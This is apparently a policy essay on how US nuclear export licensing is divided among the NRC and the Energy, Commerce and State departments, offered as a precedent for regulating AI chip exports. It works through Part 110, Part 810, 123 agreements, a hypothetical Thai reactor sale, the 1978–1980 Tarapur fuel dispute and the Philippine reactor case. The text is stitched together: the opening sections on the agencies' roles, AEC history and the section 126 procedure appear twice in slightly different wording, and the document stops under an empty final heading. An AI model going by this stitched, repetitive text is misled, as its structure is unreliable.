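# How the United States divides nuclear export control from domestic nuclear licensing, and what that suggests for controlling AI chips

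## How control of nuclear technology is divided

Several federal agencies share control of civilian nuclear technology in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a multi-member body outside the cabinet departments, licenses domestic power reactors and nuclear material, as well as exports of reactors, their main components and their fuel. The Department of Energy decides who may share nuclear know-how with foreigners. The Department of Commerce licenses exports of industrial equipment that might be used in power plants, factories or weapons programmes. The State Department negotiates the agreements under which the larger exports take place, and it tells the NRC whether the executive branch objects to a particular sale. If the NRC refuses a sale that the executive branch supports, the President can overrule it.

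Control of artificial intelligence may come to be divided in a similar way. The most capable AI systems run on large numbers of specialised chips, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already licenses exports of those chips. If the United States created an AI safety regulator, it would need a way to work alongside the agencies that license chip exports. Nuclear technology is a reasonable precedent to study because Congress gave a safety regulator and several export-control agencies overlapping parts of that field half a century ago, and they have since had to work through disagreements, gaps, delays and changes in jurisdiction.

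### From one commission to several agencies

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did most of the work of controlling nuclear technology for almost three decades. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created it as a civilian agency, which took over the wartime bomb plants and held a government monopoly on fissile material. The Act also barred exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Because exports were close to prohibited, it mattered little which agency would license them.

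The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies. They could now build and run reactors under AEC licences, and sell reactors abroad if the buyer's government had an agreement for cooperation with the United States. Lawfare's *Civil Nuclear Cooperation Through 123 Agreements* explains that the Act, which Congress has amended many times, is still the legal framework for civilian nuclear power. The Act left the AEC with two conflicting jobs, because it had to help a new industry grow and also refuse licences for plants that looked unsafe. By the early 1970s, many critics doubted that one body could do both.

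Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The AEC's licensing powers went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Weapons work, research and the promotion of nuclear power went to an energy research agency that Congress merged into the Department of Energy in 1977.

The NRC, a safety regulator, licenses exports partly because of how the 1954 Act was drafted. The Act required a licence to export a reactor under the same sections that required one to build, own or operate it. When Congress moved the AEC's licensing functions to the NRC, exports moved with them. The NRC's export rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 110—Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material*, still cite those sections (103 and 104) as part of their legal authority. Giving export licensing to the NRC also avoided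 a conflict of interest. The energy research agency inherited the government's enrichment plants, which served both foreign and American utilities, and if it had licensed its own customers' fuel, it would have had much the same conflict as the old AEC. It is hard to say how much weight Congress gave to this compared with convenience.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, passed four years after India tested a nuclear device, left reactor and fuel exports with the NRC but set out a procedure for the commission and the executive branch to follow. That procedure is now section 126 of the Atomic Energy Act (*42 USC 2155*). The Secretary of State gathers the views of the Energy, Defense and Commerce departments, then tells the NRC whether the executive branch judges that the export would be "inimical to the common defense and security". State has sixty days for this unless the Secretary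 allows more time. The NRC starts its own review in parallel and may send questions back to the executive branch. If the commission then independently finds that the export meets the criteria in the statute, it must grant the licence. If it cannot make that finding, it must publish its reasons, with any dissents, and send the application to the President, who may authorise the export anyway.

The executive branch has more power than the NRC over export licences. The NRC must deny any licence that the executive branch does not recommend, but if the commission refuses one that the executive branch does recommend, the decision moves to the President. The statute lets the commission force a public explanation and a decision by the President, which I would not call a veto.

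## How control of nuclear technology is divided

The United States divides control of civilian nuclear technology among several agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a multi-member body outside the cabinet departments, licenses domestic power reactors and nuclear material, as well as exports of reactors, their main components and their fuel. The Department of Energy decides who may share nuclear know-how with foreigners. The Department of Commerce licenses exports of industrial equipment that could be used in a power plant, a factory or a weapons programme. The State Department negotiates the agreements under which the larger exports take place and tells the NRC whether the executive branch objects to a particular sale. If the NRC refuses a sale that the executive branch supports, the President can overrule it.

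Control of artificial intelligence (AI) may come to be divided in a similar way. The most capable AI systems run on large numbers of specialised chips, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already licenses exports of those chips. If the United States created an AI safety regulator, nuclear technology would be a reasonable guide to how it might work beside the agencies that license chip exports. Congress put a nuclear safety regulator beside several export-control agencies half a century ago, and they have since had to work through disagreements, gaps, delays and changes to the boundaries between their responsibilities.

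### From one commission to several agencies

For almost three decades, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) handled most of the control of nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the AEC as a civilian agency, which took over the wartime bomb plants and held a government monopoly on fissile material. The Act also barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Because exports were nearly prohibited, it made little difference which agency would license them.

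The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build and run reactors under licences from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and to sell reactors abroad if the buyer's government had an agreement for cooperation with the United States. Congress has amended the Act many times, but it is still the legal framework for nuclear materials and facilities, as Lawfare's *Civil Nuclear Cooperation Through 123 Agreements* explains. The AEC had to help the new industry grow and also refuse licences for plants that looked unsafe, and these duties conflicted. By the early 1970s, many critics doubted that one body could do both.

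Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The AEC's licensing powers went to the new NRC, which opened in January 1975. Weapons work, research and the promotion of nuclear power went to an energy research agency that Congress merged into the Department of Energy in 1977.

The NRC, a safety regulator, came to license exports partly because of how the 1954 Act was drafted. The Act required a licence to export a reactor under the same sections that required one to make, own or use it. When Congress moved the AEC's licensing functions to the NRC, export licensing moved with them. The NRC's export rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 110—Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material*, still cite those sections (103 and 104) as part of their legal authority. There was also an argument in principle for not giving export licensing to the energy research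 agency, which inherited the government's enrichment plants. Those plants served foreign utilities as well as American ones, so the agency would have been licensing exports to its own customers and would have had much the same conflict of interest as the old AEC. It is hard to say how much weight Congress gave to that argument compared with convenience.

In 1978, four years after India tested a nuclear device, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. The act left reactor and fuel exports with the NRC but set out a procedure for the commission and the executive branch to follow, now section 126 of the Atomic Energy Act (*42 USC 2155*). The Secretary of State gathers the views of the Energy, Defense and Commerce departments, then tells the NRC whether the executive branch judges that the export would be "inimical to the common defense and security". State has sixty days to do this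 unless the Secretary allows more time. Meanwhile, the NRC starts its own review and may send questions back. It then decides for itself whether the export meets the criteria in the statute. If the commission finds that it does, it must grant the licence. If it cannot make that finding, it must publish its reasons, with any dissents, and send the application to the President, who may authorise the export anyway.

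The executive branch has more power over export licences than the NRC. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC must deny any export licence that the executive branch does not recommend. If the NRC declines to issue a licence that the executive branch does recommend, the decision moves to the President. This power is weaker than a veto, but it does force a public explanation and a presidential decision.

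The commission's export review also deals mainly with preventing weapons use and has little to do with reactor safety. For a reactor or its fuel, Part 110 requires that international inspectors have access to the exported items and that physical security be adequate. The buyer may not use the items for nuclear explosives, and it needs American consent before passing them to another country or reprocessing the fuel (chemically separating plutonium from it). A country without nuclear weapons must also accept full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities, not only the imported ones, unless the President waives that condition. Only one criterion mentions public health and safety, and it concerns the public of the United States, so an NRC export licence does not certify that the reactor will be safe where the buyer builds it.

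### Who controls what

*Nuclear Commerce* (2014), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, counted four agencies with jurisdiction over nuclear-related exports. The Department of Energy's *Export Control Compliance* lists three of them, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Departments of Energy and Commerce, as having primary jurisdiction over civilian exports. The fourth, the State Department, licenses military items, including reactors for spacecraft. Its main role in civilian exports is to negotiate agreements and speak for the executive branch.

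| Agency | What it controls | Under which rule | Whose consent or advice it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Exports of reactors, reactor components, fuel-cycle plants and nuclear material | Part 110 (10 CFR Part 110) | For reactors and their fuel, a favourable judgment from the executive branch, which State delivers |
| Department of Energy, through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Transfers of nuclear technology and assistance to foreign persons | Part 810 (10 CFR Part 810) | For case-by-case approvals, State's consent and advice from the NRC, Commerce and Defense |
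| Department of Commerce, through BIS | Dual-use items, which have both civilian and weapons uses | Export Administration Regulations | Views of other agencies, to which it refers applications |
| Department of State | 123 agreements; the executive-branch judgment on NRC export licences | Sections 123 and 126 of the Atomic Energy Act | For agreements, Energy's consent, the NRC's advice and review by Congress; for judgments, the views of Energy, Defense and Commerce |

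The NRC controls exports of physical items such as reactors under Part 110, while the Department of Energy controls exports of the know-how for designing, making or running them under Part 810. To show which reactor technology falls under Part 810, the department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* refers readers to the appendices of Part 110, where the NRC itemises the hardware. Part 810 does not apply to an export that the NRC has authorised, so a company does not need two permissions for the same shipment.

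The statute behind Energy's Part 810 rule is about helping foreigners to produce special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium). Any reactor that runs on uranium also makes some plutonium. As GAO points out, that is why the rule covers ordinary commercial reactor technology, even though a company selling a power station isn't trying to help anyone produce such material.

The division between the NRC and Commerce depends on what a part was designed for. The NRC controls exports of parts made especially for reactors, while Commerce usually controls those that would work equally well in another kind of plant. Applying this test requires judgment, which is mostly unnecessary when separating physical goods from knowledge.

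The NRC and Energy each grant two kinds of permission. The NRC's general licence and Energy's general authorization let anyone who meets the conditions export without applying. All other exports require a specific licence from the NRC or a specific authorization from Energy. The Secretary of Energy signs each specific authorization, and reviews have often run well past the department's own deadlines.

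The Department of Energy and the NRC also weigh different factors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 810.9 Grant of specific authorization* lists factors for the department to consider, including the buyer's record on non-proliferation, whether the buyer could get comparable technology elsewhere, and the political, economic and competitiveness interests of the United States. Part 110 gives the NRC no comparable commercial criterion. The department can therefore approve a transfer partly because a Russian or French supplier would otherwise win the contract, while the NRC must find that the buyer meets the statutory conditions regardless of competing suppliers.

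### 123 agreements

Before a US company can export a reactor, the United States and the importing country need a treaty-like agreement, known as a 123 agreement after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026) describes it as the framework for "significant" cooperation, which includes exports of reactors, their critical parts and reactor fuel. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* says the State Department negotiates each agreement with technical help from Energy and consults the NRC. Energy must also agree to the text. In December 2024, Energy counted 26 agreements in force, covering 50 countries plus Taiwan and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that carries out safeguards inspections. The Foreign Service Journal gave the same count of agreements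 and countries in spring 2026.

An ordinary agreement takes effect after Congress has had 90 days of continuous session to consider it, unless both chambers pass a joint resolution against it, as the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* explains. If the President exempts an agreement from one of the statutory requirements, Congress must approve it by joint resolution. The Association knows of no agreement in force that was adopted this way.

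A 123 agreement does not itself approve any sale. Each reactor export still needs an NRC licence, and the agreement is one of the conditions for getting it. The rules for know-how are looser. *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a leaflet issued by the NRC and the Department of Energy, says that companies can share reactor technology under Part 810 without a 123 agreement. This matters commercially because companies tend to share know-how first. Officials and companies told GAO that a Part 810 application is typically the first step in a relationship with a foreign partner, well before any hardware is shipped.

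A 123 agreement does not guarantee a country easy treatment under Part 810. The Department of Energy keeps a list of destinations that qualify for general authorization. Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 Generally Authorized Destination List* (2026) notes that a country must have a 123 agreement and raise no other policy or security concerns. China and Russia have agreements but are not on the list.

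### A reactor sold abroad

Suppose a US company sells a power reactor to a utility in Thailand. Thailand's status changed this year at one agency but not at another.

The company first sends the design drawings. Part 810 applies to unpublished drawings of the reactor core or the primary cooling system (the loop that carries heat away from the core), so Energy has authority over them. Brochures and other public material fall outside the export rules. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in June that the Secretary had added Thailand to the general authorization list on April 13, bringing the list to 51 destinations. The company therefore needs no advance approval for the drawings, though it must report the transfer. Before April 13 it would have needed a specific authorization, and Morgan Lewis advised firms with pending applications for commercial reactor technology that they could now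 withdraw them.

Exporters need a specific authorization under 10 CFR § 810.7 to transfer sensitive nuclear technology, such as drawings for an enrichment plant, to any destination, even one on the list of generally authorized destinations.

The NRC controls exports of the pressure vessel, the steel container that holds the core. Part 110 treats the vessel as a nuclear facility in its own right, along with the main coolant pumps, the complete control-rod system and the machines that refuel certain reactors while they run. An application to export any of these goes to the commissioners themselves and to the executive branch for its judgment. It must meet the full list of criteria, including a 123 agreement. In practice, one licence for the whole reactor would probably cover the vessel.

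Smaller reactor components, such as steam generators and control-rod drives, can go to 35 destinations under an NRC general licence. The list includes Japan and Poland but, as of July 2026, not Thailand. Each agency keeps its own list for its own purposes, so the company can send a Thai customer the drawings for a steam generator without asking permission, but has to apply before it ships the steam generator. The NRC also bars companies from using the general licence to export what amounts to a complete reactor piece by piece.

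The fuel needs separate permission from the NRC, because a licence for equipment confers no right to export nuclear material. For some of its thresholds Part 110 uses "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to uranium closer to weapons grade. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more,

effective kilograms = mass in kilograms × (enrichment)²,

with enrichment as a fraction. A kilogram of uranium at 90 percent enrichment counts as 0.81 effective kilograms, and a kilogram at 5 percent, around the top of the usual range for power reactors, counts as 0.0025. The rules require a 123 agreement for any enriched-uranium export above 0.003 effective kilograms that needs a specific licence. At 5 percent enrichment that is 1.2 kilograms of uranium. Power reactors take fuel by the tonne, so a commercial fuel contract is far over the line.

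The executive branch would review the first shipment of fuel to the Thai reactor. Review of later shipments can be simpler, since the statute lets the State Department give one judgment for a category of exports and lets the NRC rely on its earlier findings if nothing material has changed. If the utility later wants to send the fuel from Thailand to a third country, it generally needs approval from the Energy Department, unless an NRC licence already covers the new destination.

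Commerce controls exports of the turbine. It sits outside the nuclear part of the plant and turns steam into rotation much as it would in a coal-fired station, and Part 110 expressly excludes it from the definition of a nuclear facility. Commerce also controls exports of the turbine's drawings, because Part 810 does not cover technology for equipment outside the nuclear steam supply system. Whether the company needs a Commerce licence depends on the type of equipment and the destination.

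Last, the Thai utility sends an engineer to train at a power station in the United States. No equipment leaves the country, but the law treats the training as an export, called a deemed export, if it gives her access to controlled technology. The Commerce rule, *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* explains that the law treats the release as an export to that person's own country. Energy applies the same idea to nuclear technology through Part 810, which governs what the hosts may show the engineer about the reactor. The Commerce rules govern any controlled technology for the turbine that she studies.

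A Thai citizen now comes under the same general authorization as the drawings. A Chinese citizen who works for the Thai utility does not, even with permanent residence in Thailand, because Energy considers every citizenship a person holds. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt because the rules do not count them as foreign nationals. A separate general authorization covers people from unlisted countries who work at NRC-licensed plants, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities* requires them to work for a US employer, sign a confidentiality agreement and already hold unescorted access to the plant under NRC rules. The employer must also report to Energy. A visiting trainee on a Thai payroll does not meet the first condition, so the hosts would need a specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy. For an engineer on an American payroll,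 Energy's permission depends in part on a security decision made under the NRC's domestic rules.

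## Fuel for India, 1978–1980: when the commission and the President disagreed

In the Thai example, the NRC and the executive branch agree. Between 1978 and 1980 they disagreed about fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Station, a pair of American-supplied reactors near Bombay. The commission twice failed to approve exports that the State Department had recommended, and both times President Jimmy Carter authorised them himself. Such disagreements were rare. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) told Senator John Glenn in September 1980 that it had issued about 370 export licences for special nuclear material in two years. It had sent only eight export applications of any kind to the President, all for Tarapur.

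### The procedure after a refusal

Under section 126 of the Atomic Energy Act, State's judgment for the executive branch must cover how far the export meets the statutory criteria and whether the buyer has kept to its agreement with the United States. If the commission has not finished its own findings within sixty days of receiving that judgment, it must explain the delay to the applicant. After 120 days, the President may take over the decision if he finds that further delay would be excessive, but he must wait longer if the commission is holding public proceedings or promptly sent questions to the executive branch.

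When a refused application reaches the President, he applies a different test. He may authorise the export if he finds that withholding it would seriously damage American efforts against proliferation or otherwise endanger national security. He does this by executive order, which he must send to Congress with an explanation of why the export should go ahead despite the commission's decision.

Congress then has sixty days of continuous session to object. The 1978 law allowed it to block the export by concurrent resolution, which both chambers must pass but the President cannot veto.

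The commission and the President apply different tests, so they can reach opposite answers without either being wrong. A shipment may fail one of the statutory criteria even though refusing it would do more harm than sending it. But at Tarapur, they also disagreed about what the criteria were.

### A tied vote and a narrow approval

The U.S. Senate's *The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), a record of two days of hearings, describes the bargain behind the dispute. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply all the enriched uranium that Tarapur needed for about thirty years. In return, India promised to use only American fuel there, to accept inspections of it, not to use it for weapons, and not to reprocess it without American consent. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The Tarapur fuel played no part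 in the test, but the research reactor had probably used heavy water that the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes.

India refused to accept full-scope safeguards unless every other country, including those with nuclear weapons, did the same. It also said that its promises about the Tarapur fuel would bind it only as long as the United States kept supplying more. By 1980 India held over 200 tons of American fuel, and the spent portion contained more than a ton of plutonium. Ending the supply could therefore put American controls over all of that material at risk.

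The first test came six weeks after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act became law. On April 20, 1978, the commissioners split 2–2 over an application to send 7,638 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Tarapur, and without a majority they could not make the findings required for a licence. A week later Carter authorised the export. He argued in his message to Congress, *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*, that refusing the fuel would seriously undermine efforts to persuade India to accept full-scope safeguards. The Act allowed two years for those efforts, and he thought the United States should keep supplying fuel during that time. The House of Representatives defeated a motion to block the export by 227 votes to 181. The Senate did not vote, and the fuel went to India.

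The commission examined the next application, for about 16,800 kilograms, more closely. It invited written public comments on several questions, including whether India needed the fuel and how much weight to give Prime Minister Morarji Desai's promise to authorise no more nuclear explosions. This time the commission approved the licence, voting 3–2 on March 23, 1979. John Ahearne, who voted with the majority and later became chairman, gave Desai's government credit for turning away from nuclear weapons after India had already exploded a device.

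Commissioners Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford dissented. They pointed out that in less than a year the Act would stop fuel exports to any country without full-scope safeguards. India would probably refuse the safeguards, lose its supply and then consider itself released from its promises about the fuel it already had. They did not think the commission could rely on assurances that might lapse so soon. The majority was counting on Desai, who lost office within months.

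### The deadline of March 1980

India's agent, the Edlow International Company, filed two more fuel applications, one in September 1978 and the other in August 1979, each for 19,858.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 2.7 percent. State recommended approving the first on March 28, 1979. According to a chronology attached to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Edlow International Company* (1980), the commission sent State questions and received answers in July. In August it asked what the change of leadership in India meant for the application, and State did not reply until May 7, 1980. By then Indira Gandhi had returned as prime minister and declined to rule out "peaceful" nuclear explosions. The Act's two-year grace period had also ended, on March 10.

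The commission refused both fuel applications on May 16, 1980, along with five applications for replacement parts. The vote was 4–0. Commissioner Richard Kennedy missed the meeting but recorded that he would have voted with the others.

The main legal question was whether the full-scope safeguards rule, section 128 of the Atomic Energy Act, already applied. The rule covered any export application filed after September 10, 1979. It also covered an earlier application if the first export under it "would occur" on or after March 10, 1980. Edlow had filed both applications before the September date, so the answer depended on the meaning of "would occur".

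State read them as referring to the shipping date the exporter had reasonably planned when it applied. James Michel, the department's deputy legal adviser, defended this reading in a memorandum on June 18. He noted that the drafters had written "is filed" about applications but "would occur" about exports, which suggested an expected date. Earlier versions of the bill had set a firm cutoff, but Congress changed the wording after the Carter administration objected. A Senate committee had explained that the March date was meant to stop exporters from rushing to apply for fuel they would not need for years. Edlow's applications each covered about one year's fuel, with shipments due to begin before March 1980. Michel blamed the delay entirely on the US government.

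The NRC's general counsel, Leonard Bickwit, read the rule as a cutoff on actual exports. He relied on contemporary statements that Congress wanted exports to stop on a fixed date, and on the testimony of Joseph Nye, a State Department official, who had called the provision a "guillotine". Bickwit tested State's reading on an application, pending since 1975, to send highly enriched uranium to South Africa. Under that reading, even if State recommended the export in 1985, the full-scope rule would not apply, because the exporter had once expected to ship before March 1980.

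Michel had a good answer to the "guillotine" quotation, which was that Nye had used the word in 1977 to criticise a version of the bill that Congress did not pass. But Nye also testified in May 1978, after the Act became law, that a country had two years to put all its peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards if it wanted American supplies to continue. Michel's answer on South Africa was weaker. He suggested that the NRC could still reject unusual applications as attempts to get round the law, but an application could wait in a government office for ten years even if the exporter was not trying to get round the law.

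The commission probably had the better reading, though Bickwit overstated his case when he called State's position "not defensible". In March 1980 the NRC's own executive legal director had considered the same words in a case about fuel for Spain. He called the issue "extremely close" and thought only that the law probably did set a deadline. The votes of Kennedy and Joseph Hendrie also support the commission's reading. Both concluded that they could not approve the fuel, although Kennedy wrote that he would support an order from Carter authorising the exports, and Hendrie testified that he would probably have voted for them if the law had let him weigh foreign policy.

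The commission had a second ground for refusal. Section 127 requires assurances from the buyer on inspections, explosive use and reprocessing. India had given these assurances on the condition that the United States keep supplying fuel. Once section 128 threatened to end the supply, the commission could no longer find that the assurances would last. It applied the same reasoning to the replacement parts under section 109, which sets similar criteria for components.

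### Carter's second order

Before the NRC voted, State told the commissioners that Carter was prepared to authorise the export if they did not approve it. Gilinsky objected in a separate opinion. He believed State had assured Carter that the full-scope rule did not apply, and that Carter had relied on this assurance when he let the department make his intention public. The administration had therefore put itself in the position of ignoring the NRC's view of the law before it knew what that view was.

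Gilinsky also pointed out that Carter could have waived the full-scope rule for these shipments before the commission voted, told Congress and asked the NRC to apply only the remaining criteria. Hendrie and Ahearne testified that the commission might then have approved the fuel, as it had in 1979, although Gilinsky thought the exports would still have failed under section 127. By issuing a waiver, Carter would have conceded that the rule applied to India and that he was making an exception. The State Department wanted to avoid this because other countries without full-scope safeguards could then have asked for exceptions too.

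The Justice Department's *The President's Authority to Order Export of Special Nuclear Material* (June 6, 1980) concluded that the dispute over the deadline did not affect Carter's powers. The White House had asked whether section 128 limited him. The department replied that the criteria in sections 127 and 128 bound only the NRC, and that the President needed only to make the finding in section 126. It added that he could consider the full-scope rule as a statement of policy, and could also rely on his own view that the applications fell within the spirit of the grace period.

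The department's conclusion that the criteria in section 127 did not bind the President seems right. The opinion acknowledged that, under the section, the criteria "will govern exports", with no exception for exports that the President orders. But if they bound him too, he could hardly ever authorise an export that the commission had refused for failing them, and there would be little point in referring the case to him. Gilinsky and Bradford had themselves accepted in earlier opinions that the criteria did not apply to the President's decision.

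Carter signed the order on June 19, authorising the export of 39,718 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and the replacement parts. In his message to Congress that day, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980), he argued that a refusal would let India claim that the United States had broken their agreement and that India could therefore reprocess the old fuel. Supplying the fuel, he said, would preserve the inspections and keep talks going. He also wanted better relations with India after the revolution in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Carter added that he thought both applications fell within the grace period, so his order set no precedent for exceptions to the full-scope rule.

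The commission's staff had given Congress some reason to doubt the urgency by calculating that the Tarapur reactors had enough fuel to run until at least December 1982. India's fuel-fabrication plant needed new uranium by about September 1980 to keep working at its normal rate, but the first shipment could arrive eighteen months after that without interrupting the reactors. The State Department counted the plant's needs as part of the American obligation. Ahearne told the senators that, in his personal view, the second shipment did not seem to be needed yet.

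Gilinsky thought the administration's argument would justify every future shipment too. India would have more American fuel each year, so the threat to reprocess it would grow. If the United States was worried about a hundred bombs' worth of plutonium, he testified, it would be twice as worried about two hundred. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, replied that the exports would preserve India's obligations for another year or two and give the United States time for talks. When Frank Church, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, said the administration could give the same reasons again next year, Christopher would not rule out further supplies. His case for sending this fuel was plausible, but he did not say at what point the United States would stop.

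On September 18 the House voted 298–97 to block the export, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), though a separate tally in the same source gives 299–98. The Senate sided with Carter. In *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), a statement issued on September 24, the White House welcomed the Senate's support as bipartisan. Carter's order stood because blocking the export required a concurrent resolution passed by both chambers.

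### How much the refusal counted

These events can be read as the procedure working as Congress intended. The commission applied the law as it understood it and published its reasons. Carter made the finding that the Act required, and both chambers voted on the result. The commission's order also stated that its inability to issue the licences "should not be read as a recommendation one way or the other". Ahearne told the senators that the commission's decision was regulatory and that other parts of the government could deal with foreign policy.

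However, the refusal had little visible effect on Carter. In 1978 he overrode the tied vote within a week. In 1980 he took about five weeks, during which the administration reviewed its decision. But a *New York Times* report reprinted in the U.S. Senate record said that Secretary of State Edmund Muskie and other aides advised him to sign mainly because the United States had already told India it would send the fuel. If so, the early announcement, which had offended the commission, also made it harder for Carter to change his mind after reading the commission's reasons.

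The NRC had more effect on how the administration explained itself. On May 7 State gave the NRC a single sentence on why section 128 did not apply. After the refusal, State wrote a full legal memorandum, and Christopher had to defend the decision before two Senate committees. He assured them that the two shipments would not set a precedent for applications filed after September 10, 1979. The refusal also brought the export before Congress. Section 126 gave Congress no vote on the licence the NRC approved in 1979, but in 1980 a Senate majority could have joined the House and stopped the fuel.

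The Supreme Court removed much of that power in 1983. In *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, it held that Congress can overturn an executive decision of this kind only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the President, who may veto it. A concurrent resolution never goes to the President. Carter had raised the same constitutional objection when he signed the 1978 Act and again in both of his messages on Tarapur. The Justice Department had declined to comment on it. The Court did not rule on section 126 itself, and the U.S. Code still contains the provision for a concurrent resolution, but the reasoning in *Chadha* applies to that provision.

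To stop an export order now, Congress would have to pass a law, and it would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber if the President vetoed it. The Tarapur export would still have gone ahead under this rule. About 75 percent of the House members voting in 1980 opposed it, enough to override a veto, but the Senate did not produce even a simple majority against it. Today, however, a President who overrules the NRC can prevail with the support of little more than a third of either chamber. The commission's refusal can still force the President to give reasons in public, but it is a weaker check than in 1980, when simple majorities in both chambers could stop an export.

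### Should the commission license exports at all?

Some commissioners doubted that the NRC should have this job. Kennedy wrote that foreign governments would struggle to understand how an agency outside the President's control could set aside the Secretary of State's recommendation, and how the President could then overrule the agency. He thought the process would make the United States look like an unreliable supplier and lead buyers to turn to other countries or make their own fuel. Ahearne also thought it inappropriate for the NRC to make foreign policy, though he did not think the 1980 decision had required it to.

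Senator Charles Mathias asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1980 what it added to the executive branch's review. He cited an estimate, which he attributed to Ahearne, that nuclear exports took up 38 percent of the commissioners' time. The commission's reply gave two quite different accounts of the burden. Ahearne explained that he had counted official papers. In the year after the 1978 Act, 38 percent of the 962 papers sent to the commissioners concerned international matters of all kinds, and 23 percent concerned exports, up from 14 percent the year before.

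Gilinsky and Bradford thought even the lower figure was misleading, because many of the papers were notices of routine exports that the staff handled. They estimated that non-proliferation concerns related to exports took less than 10 percent of the commissioners' time and less than 1 percent of the agency's resources. The commission had spent about 7.6 percent of its meeting time on non-proliferation over the twenty-three months after the Act took effect, and only 4.1 percent in the most recent year.

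Meeting time is probably a better guide than a count of papers, but it leaves out the work that commissioners did alone. Ahearne's opinion on the 1979 Tarapur licence ran to thirty pages. He and his colleagues issued it five days before the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. The timing gave critics an obvious reason to ask whether a safety regulator should spend its time on India.

The commissioners also disagreed about the NRC's expertise. Ahearne and Hendrie thought that the NRC's knowledge was much like that of the executive agencies, which had more specialists. Gilinsky and Bradford argued that regulating nuclear material at home made the NRC better at judging safeguards abroad. The way the reviews worked gave some support to this view. The executive branch usually cited the IAEA's general conclusion that its inspectors had found no significant diversion of nuclear material.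 The NRC's staff looked at how each country measured and accounted for its material, and at whether the inspectors could detect a loss in time. But the staff often had very little detailed information, and the commission depended on the executive branch for intelligence.

The 1980 refusal gives little support to the argument from expertise, because it depended on the meaning of a deadline and on how far to trust India's promises. It fits better with the commission's other reason to Mathias, independence. During the Senate debate on the 1978 Act, Senator Charles Percy had argued for a strong independent check because agencies pursuing their own interests might overlook the risk of proliferation. State had an agreement to keep and a relationship with India to protect, and it adopted the reading of the law that allowed the export. Hendrie and Kennedy shared much of State's view of the policy,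 but they did not have to defend its diplomacy, and they read the law differently. Congress left export licensing with the NRC.

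## A reactor for the Philippines, 1980–1981: who reviews the safety of exports

On May 6, 1980, ten days before it refused the fuel for India, the NRC approved the export of a power reactor to the Philippines without considering whether the reactor would be safe there. A coalition of American and Filipino environmental groups sued, arguing that the law required the commission to consider this before granting the licence. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1981), two judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the licence for different reasons.

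### The plant at Napot Point

The Philippine government agreed in June 1974 to buy the country's first nuclear power station from Westinghouse. The 620-megawatt plant would stand at Napot Point, in Bataan province on Luzon island. The Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances American exports, authorised more than $600 million in loans and guarantees. Westinghouse applied for an export licence in November 1976.

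The challengers objected mainly to the site, which lay on the flank of a volcano, Mount Natib, about five miles from the mountain itself. Three more volcanoes stood within ninety miles, and the region was prone to earthquakes. In 1978 an IAEA mission called the site "unique to the industry" for its volcanic risk. It concluded that an eruption of Natib was credible enough for the designers to plan for, and it wanted more work on earthquakes. The Philippines had never run anything larger than a small research reactor.

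The plant was about twelve miles from the US naval base at Subic Bay and about forty from Clark Air Force Base. The court said there were 32,000 American service members at the two bases. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Nuclear Export to Philippines* (1981), a comment by a lawyer for one of the challengers, gives a figure of 21,000 Americans and notes that Manila was 45 miles from the plant.

The State Department recommended the export in December 1977, but six weeks later it asked the NRC to wait so that it could study the site further and look into alleged improprieties in the contract. Meanwhile, construction continued with materials that did not need an NRC licence. Westinghouse sued in August 1979 to force a decision. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Westinghouse Electric Corp. v. Hendrie* (1979), State settled the matter ten days later by promising final action within five weeks.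 State recommended the reactor export on September 28.

By then the Philippine government had its own doubts. President Ferdinand Marcos had suspended construction in June, after the Three Mile Island accident, and appointed the Puno Commission to study the reactor. In November it reported that the plant "as designed is not safe" and needed fundamental changes. Marcos said he would cancel the project unless the hazards were fixed. Judge Malcolm Wilkey later wrote that the Puno inquiry was part of the Philippine response that had apparently eased State's concerns. The dates do not support this, because the inquiry reported seven weeks after State recommended the reactor.

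### What the NRC agreed to consider

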